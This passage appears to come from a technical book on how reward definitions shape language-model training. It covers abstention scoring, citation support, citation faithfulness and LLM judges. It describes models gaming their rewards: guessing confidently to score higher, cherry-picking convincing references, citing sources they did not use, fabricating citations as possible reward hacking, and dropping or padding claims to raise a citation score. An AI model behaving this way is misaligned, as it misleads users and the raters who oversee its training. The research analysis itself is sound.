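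None of these methods can determine how long an answer should be. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants one word, while someone who asks how to contest a parking fine may want a page. A developer who removes every effect of length from the reward may also lose useful detail. The length rule that Wu and colleagues wrote for book summaries is a more promising guide to length. A developer could adapt it for general answers by asking raters what the user would lose if each answer stopped earlier.

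### Hedging and guessing

Some of InstructGPT's answers were long because they hedged. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. It mentioned the size of the cannonball, the distance and the material of the pumpkin, then listed several possible outcomes. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

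Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly to blame, because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The instruction was sensible for questions with no clear answer, but raters could easily recognise hedging whether or not a question called for it. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the instruction.

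Other ways of scoring answers have the opposite effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these *hallucinations*.

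Part of the explanation comes from the first stage of training, before raters are involved. A birthday doesn't follow from other facts, so a model that hasn't seen it can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting the statements it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

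A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because developers try to do well on tests that count only correct answers. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns a tenth of a point on average. Of ten popular tests the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge with a rubric, and they thought the judge might score an abstention below a fair answer containing a false claim.

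### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it should be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the stated threshold. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

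which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but that doesn't match its own formula and would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.)

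Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold, and that popular existing tests should adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do better on some tests and a bold one on others, so no model can be best at both. A model that is told the penalty can adjust to each threshold, and a tester can vary the threshold to check whether the model's error rate changes as it should.

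This requires a model to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier OpenAI results showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the same as the rule above with a threshold of 50%. They compared it with a two-way reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

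Their training method samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one credit based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the model makes two attempts, one wrong and one "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, both score −1, so neither gets any credit and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the average and the wrong answer below it, so training makes abstention more likely. In general, an abstention gets positive credit when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and negative credit when it has fewer. The model should therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

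Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a judge deciding whether each answer was correct. These are the results for one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, when it also received documents found by a search:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
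| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with the two-way reward, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers by about 20 points. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward answered "I don't know" 84.5% of the time, while some of the others were wrong nearly every time.

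The drop in correct answers was larger in other settings. Without search results, the second model, Qwen 2.5, answered 22.7% of questions correctly before training and 18.6% afterwards, averaged over four datasets. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for legal or medical questions, but someone who wants suggestions to check for themselves might not.

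### How much should an abstention earn?

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalising abstention directly. If an abstention earns $a$ points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. A reward of half a point therefore sets the threshold at 75%, the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points. The table gives Wei and colleagues' results on CRAG, scored in two ways. Both give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, but they differ in the penalty for a wrong answer. The last column is a new calculation from the published percentages.

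| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, and they describe the model trained with a reward of half a point as abstaining too much. That conclusion depends on their score, in which one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer. If each wrong answer subtracts 3 points, the model that abstains most scores highest. The gaps between the last two rows are small and may partly be noise. Still, the experiment can't determine the right reward for abstaining, because somebody first has to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

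A model that answers "I don't know" to everything scores zero on this measure. That is higher than the score of the original Llama model, which averaged −20.9 across the four datasets without search results because it was right about 32% of the time and wrong about 53%. Few users would consider a model that never answers better, and a developer who looked only at the score could end up with a model that says "I don't know" too often.

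In one of their comparison methods, Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 256 times and trained it to say "I don't know" wherever none of the attempts was correct. On grade-school mathematics, the resulting model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

Later work on mathematics problems also found that the size of the reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with different rewards for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training on examples of abstention beforehand could also help if applied carefully.

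### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with a known answer. In ordinary chat, the reward comes from a model of raters' preferences, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about guessing to this case. If raters favour fluent and confident answers, training will teach the model to make things up confidently.

That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic in the same way. A test that gives zero for "I don't know" always favours a guess, while a rater can prefer "I don't know" to an answer she knows is wrong, so the result depends on how often raters notice mistakes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and a rater prefers any answer to "I don't know" unless she sees that it's wrong. If she notices 40% of wrong answers, she'll choose the guess 72% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula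 converts to an advantage of nearly one point of reward. If she notices every mistake, she'll choose the guess only 30% of the time, and the reward will favour abstention. Having raters check facts may therefore discourage guessing more than adding another sentence about honesty to their instructions.

InstructGPT also shows that training on raters' preferences doesn't always make a model answer more confidently. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state falsehoods confidently.

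Longer answers are harder to score because they are rarely just right or wrong. A biography may contain forty correct statements and one wrong date. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a tester could count any answer with a false statement as an error, but admit that counting the errors in each answer would be more natural. They also point out that a model can express uncertainty by leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a correct answer about mobile phones doesn't help, but a rater who sees only the question and the answer can't tell that the user meant landlines. The definition of a good answer would have to give credit for asking which kind of phone the user meant, as OpenAI's instructions did for requests that were too confusing to answer.

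## What counts as a well-cited answer?

A rater can penalise a false statement only if she notices it's false, and for most factual questions she would have to look it up. Nakano and colleagues faced this problem when they trained WebGPT on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked why society decided that certain words were "bad". Checking an answer could take a lot of reading, and two raters might still disagree afterwards. So the researchers had the model quote passages from the web pages it visited, and asked raters whether those passages supported the answer.

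Nakano and colleagues told raters to count a claim as *supported* if it was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Raters didn't have to do their own research or decide whether the claim was true. Nakano and colleagues argued that support is much easier to judge than truth, especially for technical or vague claims. It's also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking support, which should make raters agree more often and reduce the number of ratings a developer needs. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, roughly the same as InstructGPT's, although each comparison involved two long answers and all their references.

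### WebGPT's seven steps

The procedure for comparing two answers was much more detailed than the one for summaries:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or is unsuitable.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
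6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful their information is at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer overall.

For the last step, raters were to use their best judgement but give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. The second factor was whether it answered the core question, and the third was whether it gave other helpful information. Coherence and citation errors ranked fourth. Irrelevant information ranked last, though it could count for more in extreme cases.

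A rater who followed this order strictly would prefer an answer that missed the question but supported every claim to one that answered the question but added an unsupported remark. The order also does little to discourage padding, because extra helpful information ranks two places above irrelevance. That may partly explain why reward models trained on these comparisons learned to favour longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues later found.

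A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole procedure only 10% of the time, and otherwise only the final rating was required. Training used only that final rating and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps could still help by making raters read carefully before they chose.

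Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers removed the citations and gave new raters much shorter instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. About 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether you'll succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", a claim taken from an unreliable website.

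### Plausible and supported

DeepMind built a similar system, GopherCite, on a model with 280 billion parameters. It gives a short answer and a single quotation from a page found through Google (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The software lets the model quote only text that appears on the page, so it can't invent the quotation. Raters decided whether the quotation backed up the answer.

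Raters made two yes-or-no judgements about each answer. It was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and not if it was off-topic or incoherent. The definition of *supported* was stricter: "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters were to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information or happened to know that it was false. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

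The two judgements can come apart in both directions, as these examples from the paper show.

| Question | GopherCite's answer | Quotation | Plausible | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? | Western Asia | Goats descend from a wild ibex in western Asia | Yes | Yes |
| When did the pubs run dry in the poem "9-3"? | Saturday 17 March 1977 | Lines from the poem that give no date | Yes | No |
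| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | Because they are the only fruit that does | Strawberries are the only fruit that does | No | Yes |

If one answer passed both tests and the other didn't, raters had to prefer the one that passed. Otherwise they could choose for themselves, and the instructions suggested favouring answers that were helpful, natural and quick to read. The reward model learned to predict their preferences and, as a second task, whether an answer would pass both tests. The separate judgements therefore directly influenced GopherCite's training, but not WebGPT's.

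Neither the raters nor the reward model saw the rest of the page that a quotation came from. Menick and colleagues kept it from the reward model on purpose, so that the model would judge the same material as a person using the system. But the next paragraph on the page can show that a quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, and the raters couldn't check for this.

The researchers wrote different instructions for comparing GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers, including the line "Convincing answers are better". They merged each GopherCite answer with its quotation to look like a Reddit post, and no longer asked raters about support. Raters could consider how reliable a linked page seemed from its title or address, but couldn't open it. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 43% of the time, counting ties as half. One rater said choosing was sometimes hard because both answers gave much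 the same information in different words.

That line applied only to this evaluation, so it can't have taught GopherCite to be convincing. The definition of "supported" could have, because raters applying it also had to judge whether they were convinced. A rater with only a quotation to go on can't report much more than that.

### Declining the hardest questions

GopherCite's best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set of ELI5 questions. Raters judged 83.5% of the human-written answers to the factual questions, which also came with evidence, to be plausible and supported. The sets were small (115 and 121 questions), so the figures are uncertain by six or seven points either way. The ELI5 set was also easier than the forum's questions as a whole, because the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a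 link.

The researchers then let the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers passed both tests. The table shows the results per 100 questions, using 90% and 80% as the pass rates.

| Questions | Attempted | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
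|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | All | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual | 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5 | All | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

The system gave up about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones on the factual questions, and 11 to avoid 19 on ELI5 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does, as with the scoring rules for abstention described earlier. The system applies the threshold to the reward model's prediction of what raters will like, so the threshold helps only with mistakes that raters would catch.

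### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues had raters judge their model's answers to TruthfulQA questions for both support and truth. Raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers to be plausible and supported by their quotations. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without the quotations but with a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% to be both true and informative.

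GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported.

They shouldn't have done so under the written definition, since they surely knew that Red Bull doesn't give people wings. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem. Menick and colleagues point out that the training data hadn't covered cases like this, and that the format made a true answer difficult. No web page says that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, so a model that must quote something has nothing to quote. By contrast, GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because many articles debunk the claim that they use only 10% of it.

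The original Gopher model, which answered without quotations, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. Gopher's rate was higher partly because it avoided more questions. Training taught GopherCite to always answer directly, which it did 96.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for Gopher.

Some true statements are hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Few people would doubt it, but the obvious way to prove it is to list every president's occupations. If a definition requires a quotation for each claim, a model does better by avoiding such claims.

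Both teams also warned about cherry-picking. A model might cite a study that convinces a rater who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues said their procedure gives models an incentive to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

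Cherry-picking is harder to fix than the Red Bull mistake. A rater who follows the definition properly will reject the answer that Red Bull gives you wings, but may well approve one that cites a cherry-picked study, because the study does support the answer. To catch the problem, she would need to see the evidence on the other side. Both teams suggested *debate*, in which another model looks for evidence against the answer, but neither tried it in these experiments.

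Citations could also make the remaining errors more harmful. Nakano and colleagues noted that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3 but looked more authoritative, partly because of its references, so people might trust it too much.

### Scoring citations with a formula

Having people check every claim is slow, so later developers gave the job to a judge model. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Their training combined several rewards, one of which scored only the citations.

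The judge first splits a report into separate claims. For each claim with a citation, it reads the cited snippets together and gives two scores:

- Support, $r$, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't.
- Relevance, $p$, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. (The paper calls this "precision".)

If a claim has no citation, $p$ is automatically 1 and the judge decides whether the claim needs one. If it does, $r$ is 0, and if it doesn't, $r$ is 1. The formula then combines the two scores for each claim:

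$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

with $f = 0$ when both are zero. The citation reward for the whole answer is

$$R = 0.6 \times (\text{average } f) + 0.4 \times (\text{share of citations that resolve})$$

A citation resolves if it points to a snippet that the model actually retrieved. An answer with no citations gets zero for this part.

Suppose a user asks how late in the day she can drink coffee, and the model answers with four claims. The example and its scores are invented.

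| Claim | Citation | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee contains caffeine. | None, and doesn't need one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. | Snippet 1, which fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The effect lasts at least six hours. | Snippet 2, which partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Most people should stop drinking coffee by 2 p.m. | None, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

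The average $f$ is 0.67 and both citations resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

| Change to the answer | Average $f$ | Share that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Delete the 2 p.m. claim | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Cite a snippet that fully supports the 2 p.m. claim | 0.92 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cite a snippet that partly supports it | 0.83 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cite an irrelevant snippet for it | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
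| Cite a snippet that doesn't exist for it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Add another claim that needs no citation | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Delete both the 2 p.m. claim and the six-hour claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Deleting the uncited claim raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.93. Citing a source that fully supports the claim would raise it slightly more, but the model may not find one, and it can always delete the claim. If the best available source supports the claim only partly, deleting the claim gives a higher reward than citing that source. The last version gets the highest reward. It states, with perfect citations, that coffee contains caffeine and that caffeine blocks adenosine, but it doesn't tell the user when to stop drinking coffee.

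Deleting a claim can improve an answer. If nobody can find a source for a piece of medical advice, perhaps the answer shouldn't include it. But the formula doesn't measure what the answer left out, so it doesn't account for whether a deleted claim was essential. It also rewards padding with obvious statements, which raise the average without needing any evidence.

The relevance score has very little effect. A snippet that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, and if the support score is zero, $f$ is zero regardless of relevance. The main effect of combining the two scores is that partial support receives 0.67 instead of 0.5. Because the judge reads all of a claim's snippets together, adding a useless citation to a good one may not lower the score either.

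The penalty for citations that don't resolve is more useful because it makes an invented source score worse than no source, and a program can check whether a citation resolves without any judgement. An irrelevant snippet, however, scores the same as a missing citation for a claim that needs one.

Most of these weaknesses probably mattered less in DR Tulu's training than the arithmetic suggests. The main reward came from rubrics on the content of each report, which changed during training, so a model that left out the answer could lose points there. Shao and colleagues also mention that a model could copy retrieved text word for word to get a high citation score, and say that the rubrics can penalise this.

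The researchers used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps of the main training run. When they split a run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, the two performed comparably. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific reports that partly measures citation quality, but the researchers attribute their gains to the rubrics. The formula is a clear example of how to define a well-cited answer, but there is little evidence that it improved this model's reports.

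### Did the model use the source it cited?

A cited source can support a claim even if the model never relied on that source. A model may write an answer from memory and then look for a passage that seems to fit, which researchers call *post-rationalization*. They call a citation *faithful* if the model used the source to produce its answer. DR Tulu's formula doesn't measure faithfulness, and Menick and colleagues said they didn't try to guarantee it when training GopherCite.

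Developers often train search models by rewarding only correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether this also makes citations more faithful. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved passages.) They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with three search models that other researchers had trained from it this way. All four began with the same weights, so any difference should come from the training.

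In the test, which adapts earlier work by another group, the researchers give a model a question and five passages and instruct it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copy four consecutive words from one sentence of its answer into a passage that the sentence didn't cite, run the model again, and check whether the citation moves to the altered passage. The original source is still there, so a model that chooses citations by meaning should still cite it.

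In one case, the base model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often a model would cite the altered passage without the added words. In their main test that rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The whole effect therefore comes from the four words. These are the percentages of cited sentences whose citation moved:

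| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly stayed within a couple of points of the base model, and R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers does not improve citation faithfulness, and that developers have to train and measure faithfulness separately.

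The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. With about 500 questions per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly seven percentage points. It could easily have missed a drop from 14% to 10%, which would be a worthwhile improvement. On RAGTruth, where the base rate was 2.9%, a seven-point drop was impossible. On the other datasets, the results make a large improvement unlikely, and the table shows no sign of a consistent small one.

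The researchers also switched off the models' own searches and gave them all the same passages to make the comparison fair. But the three search models had been trained to find their own evidence, and they might cite that evidence differently.

It's also debatable how much a moved citation reveals. Once the researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about the Joker, the passage contains some evidence for the claim, though it's poor evidence. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't directly show that one in seven citations to unaltered passages is unfaithful, which is how the paper describes the result.

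An unfaithful citation may do no harm to a reader who only wants to check a claim, if the source supports that claim. It matters more if she wants to know why the model gave its answer, or whether the answer would change if the source turned out to be wrong.

### Asking for sources that don't exist

A model without a search tool can cite works that don't exist, and a rater who doesn't look them up may still be impressed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training after the initial imitation stage makes fake citations more common. He registered his predictions and methods before querying any model, so readers could tell if he later changed them to suit the results.

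The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, science and medicine. A third asked for well-known works and a third for real works that few people cite. The rest had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave had to be fake. Naboulsi tested twelve versions of open models on the questions, taken from different stages of training, and later added three more.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the models with only initial training to 56.7% in those with further training. The clearest result came from changing only the prompt given to each model. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with further training, but not in the original three without it. The change in fabrication differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points.

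When Naboulsi added the three extra versions, the difference was still 41.5 points. However, one of them, a larger model without further training, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the drop in fabrication among the first three versions may not generalize.

Requests for citations also produce longer answers, which give a model more opportunities to make things up. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 28.4 points more than this prompt did. Under the analysis he originally registered, before corrections, the gap was 12.6 points. Both figures suggest that length doesn't fully explain the increase, but the size of the effect depends on the analysis.

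He also trained a simple preference model based only on superficial features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of the models with further training higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A rater who counted sources without checking them would make the same choice. This shows how such ratings could reward fake citations, but not that the ratings used to train these models did.

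One of Naboulsi's predictions failed. He expected that if the models had learned to fabricate because it was rewarded, fabrication would increase most where the incentive to do so was strongest. It didn't, with either twelve or fifteen versions. The study had a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect with twelve versions and an 83% chance with fifteen, so it could have missed a real effect, but the estimate with fifteen was slightly in the opposite direction.

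Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking. They could also arise because further training teaches models to follow instructions, which leads them to try to provide sources when asked, whether or not they know any. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

The fabrication rates may be too high. A judge with web search decided whether each work existed, but its searches became less reliable during the study, so it sometimes failed to find real works and counted them as fake. Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper limits. He checked the judge against labels made by only one person.

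Systems that cite retrieved passages avoid part of this problem. WebGPT and GopherCite could quote only text from pages they had opened or received, and DR Tulu's formula penalised citations that didn't match a retrieved snippet. When a model writes a reference from memory, somebody has to search the published literature to check that it exists. Retrieval doesn't prevent all fabrication, though. Naboulsi cites earlier research reporting fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of real cases before they answer.

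## What changes when the rater is a language model?

A language model judge retains nothing from one rating to the next. For each rating, the developer's software sends it the task definition again, along with the question and the answer. The prompt therefore has to include whatever human raters would remember from practice and discussion.

The definition of a good answer is much easier to change when the rater is a language model. A developer who wants people to apply a new rule has to retrain them and pay for new ratings. With a language model, she edits the prompt and runs the ratings again.

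### Written principles

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, kept about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness but had a language model make all of the roughly 183,000 comparisons of harmlessness (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). The "constitution" in the paper's title was a short list of principles.

The researchers used the principles in two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge chose between them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to decide which answer was less harmful and pick the one that "a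 wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer's letter. If it gave 55% to (A), the reward model learned that A was slightly better, whereas a human rater's choice of A would have counted as an outright win. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that caps the reward difference between two answers at about 0.4 points.

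For each comparison, the software picked one of 16 principles at random, many of them similar, so the reward model learned a kind of average of the 16 wordings. Bai and colleagues found this more robust than using one principle throughout, though they don't give a measurement.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the two policies had learned from different definitions. In earlier work, Anthropic had simply asked people which answer was more or less harmful, and they had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained the objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. The human ratings used in training predated this change, so part of the judge's advantage may come from a better definition.

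With too much training, the model being trained became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and this seemed to help. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read and debate, unlike tens of thousands of ratings.

### Short and detailed prompts

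In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) tested how much a judge gains from a fuller definition. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge replaces human raters. The researchers used PaLM 2, Google's leading family of language models at the time, as the judge and compared its choices with existing human ratings. For summaries, the short prompt called the judge an expert rater and asked which of two was better. The detailed prompt also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, in much the same terms as Stiennon and colleagues had used for their 1-to-7 scales.

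| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The detailed definition raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and made almost no difference to agreement on helpfulness. Each figure comes from three to four thousand comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing helped at least as much as several paragraphs of definitions.

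Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries benefited more because rating them is a more complex task. Another reason may be that the people who rated the summaries had learned definitions very similar to those in the detailed prompt, so the prompt described the standard that the judge had to match.

The choice of judge mattered far more than the length of the prompt. With the detailed prompt and reasoning, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 78.0% of summaries, a smaller one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among human raters in the original project. This comparison favors the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are presumably easier.

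They also trained two policies to see whether the prompt affected the final summaries. People preferred the policy based on the detailed prompt with reasoning to the one based on the short prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The two prompts differed in both detail and reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the definition. The reward model trained on the short prompt's ratings predicted human preferences more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%) but produced the worse policy. Agreement with human ratings is evidently an imperfect guide to how useful a judge will be in training.

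The judge was a good substitute for people. Evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on the judge's ratings to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human ratings. Lee and colleagues estimated that each comparison cost 6 cents with the judge and 67 cents with a person.

In these experiments, as in Anthropic's, the judge rated a fixed set of answers and a reward model learned from the ratings. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having a judge score every new answer during training. They averaged the possible marks out of ten, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 produced a score of 7.4. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size (56% after adjusting for length). Without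 a reward model, there is one fewer step at which training can depart from the written definition. The judge also applies the definition to the policy's current answers rather than to samples from before training.

### A rubric for each question

A single definition that covers every question can't list what a particular answer should contain. It can require completeness, but the judge still has to determine what a complete answer about kidney stones includes. Several groups therefore write a separate rubric for each question.

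Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test, which has 5,000 conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of criteria at 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. A physician who has read the conversation can say what a good reply should include, such as telling somebody with chest pain to call an ambulance.

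Writing rubrics by hand for a large training set would be very expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write them. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, they gave an OpenAI model the question and a reference answer and asked for a list of criteria that a judge could check separately. Each criterion also got a category and a weight. In one of their examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The rubric, in shortened form, is:

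| Criterion | Category | Weight |
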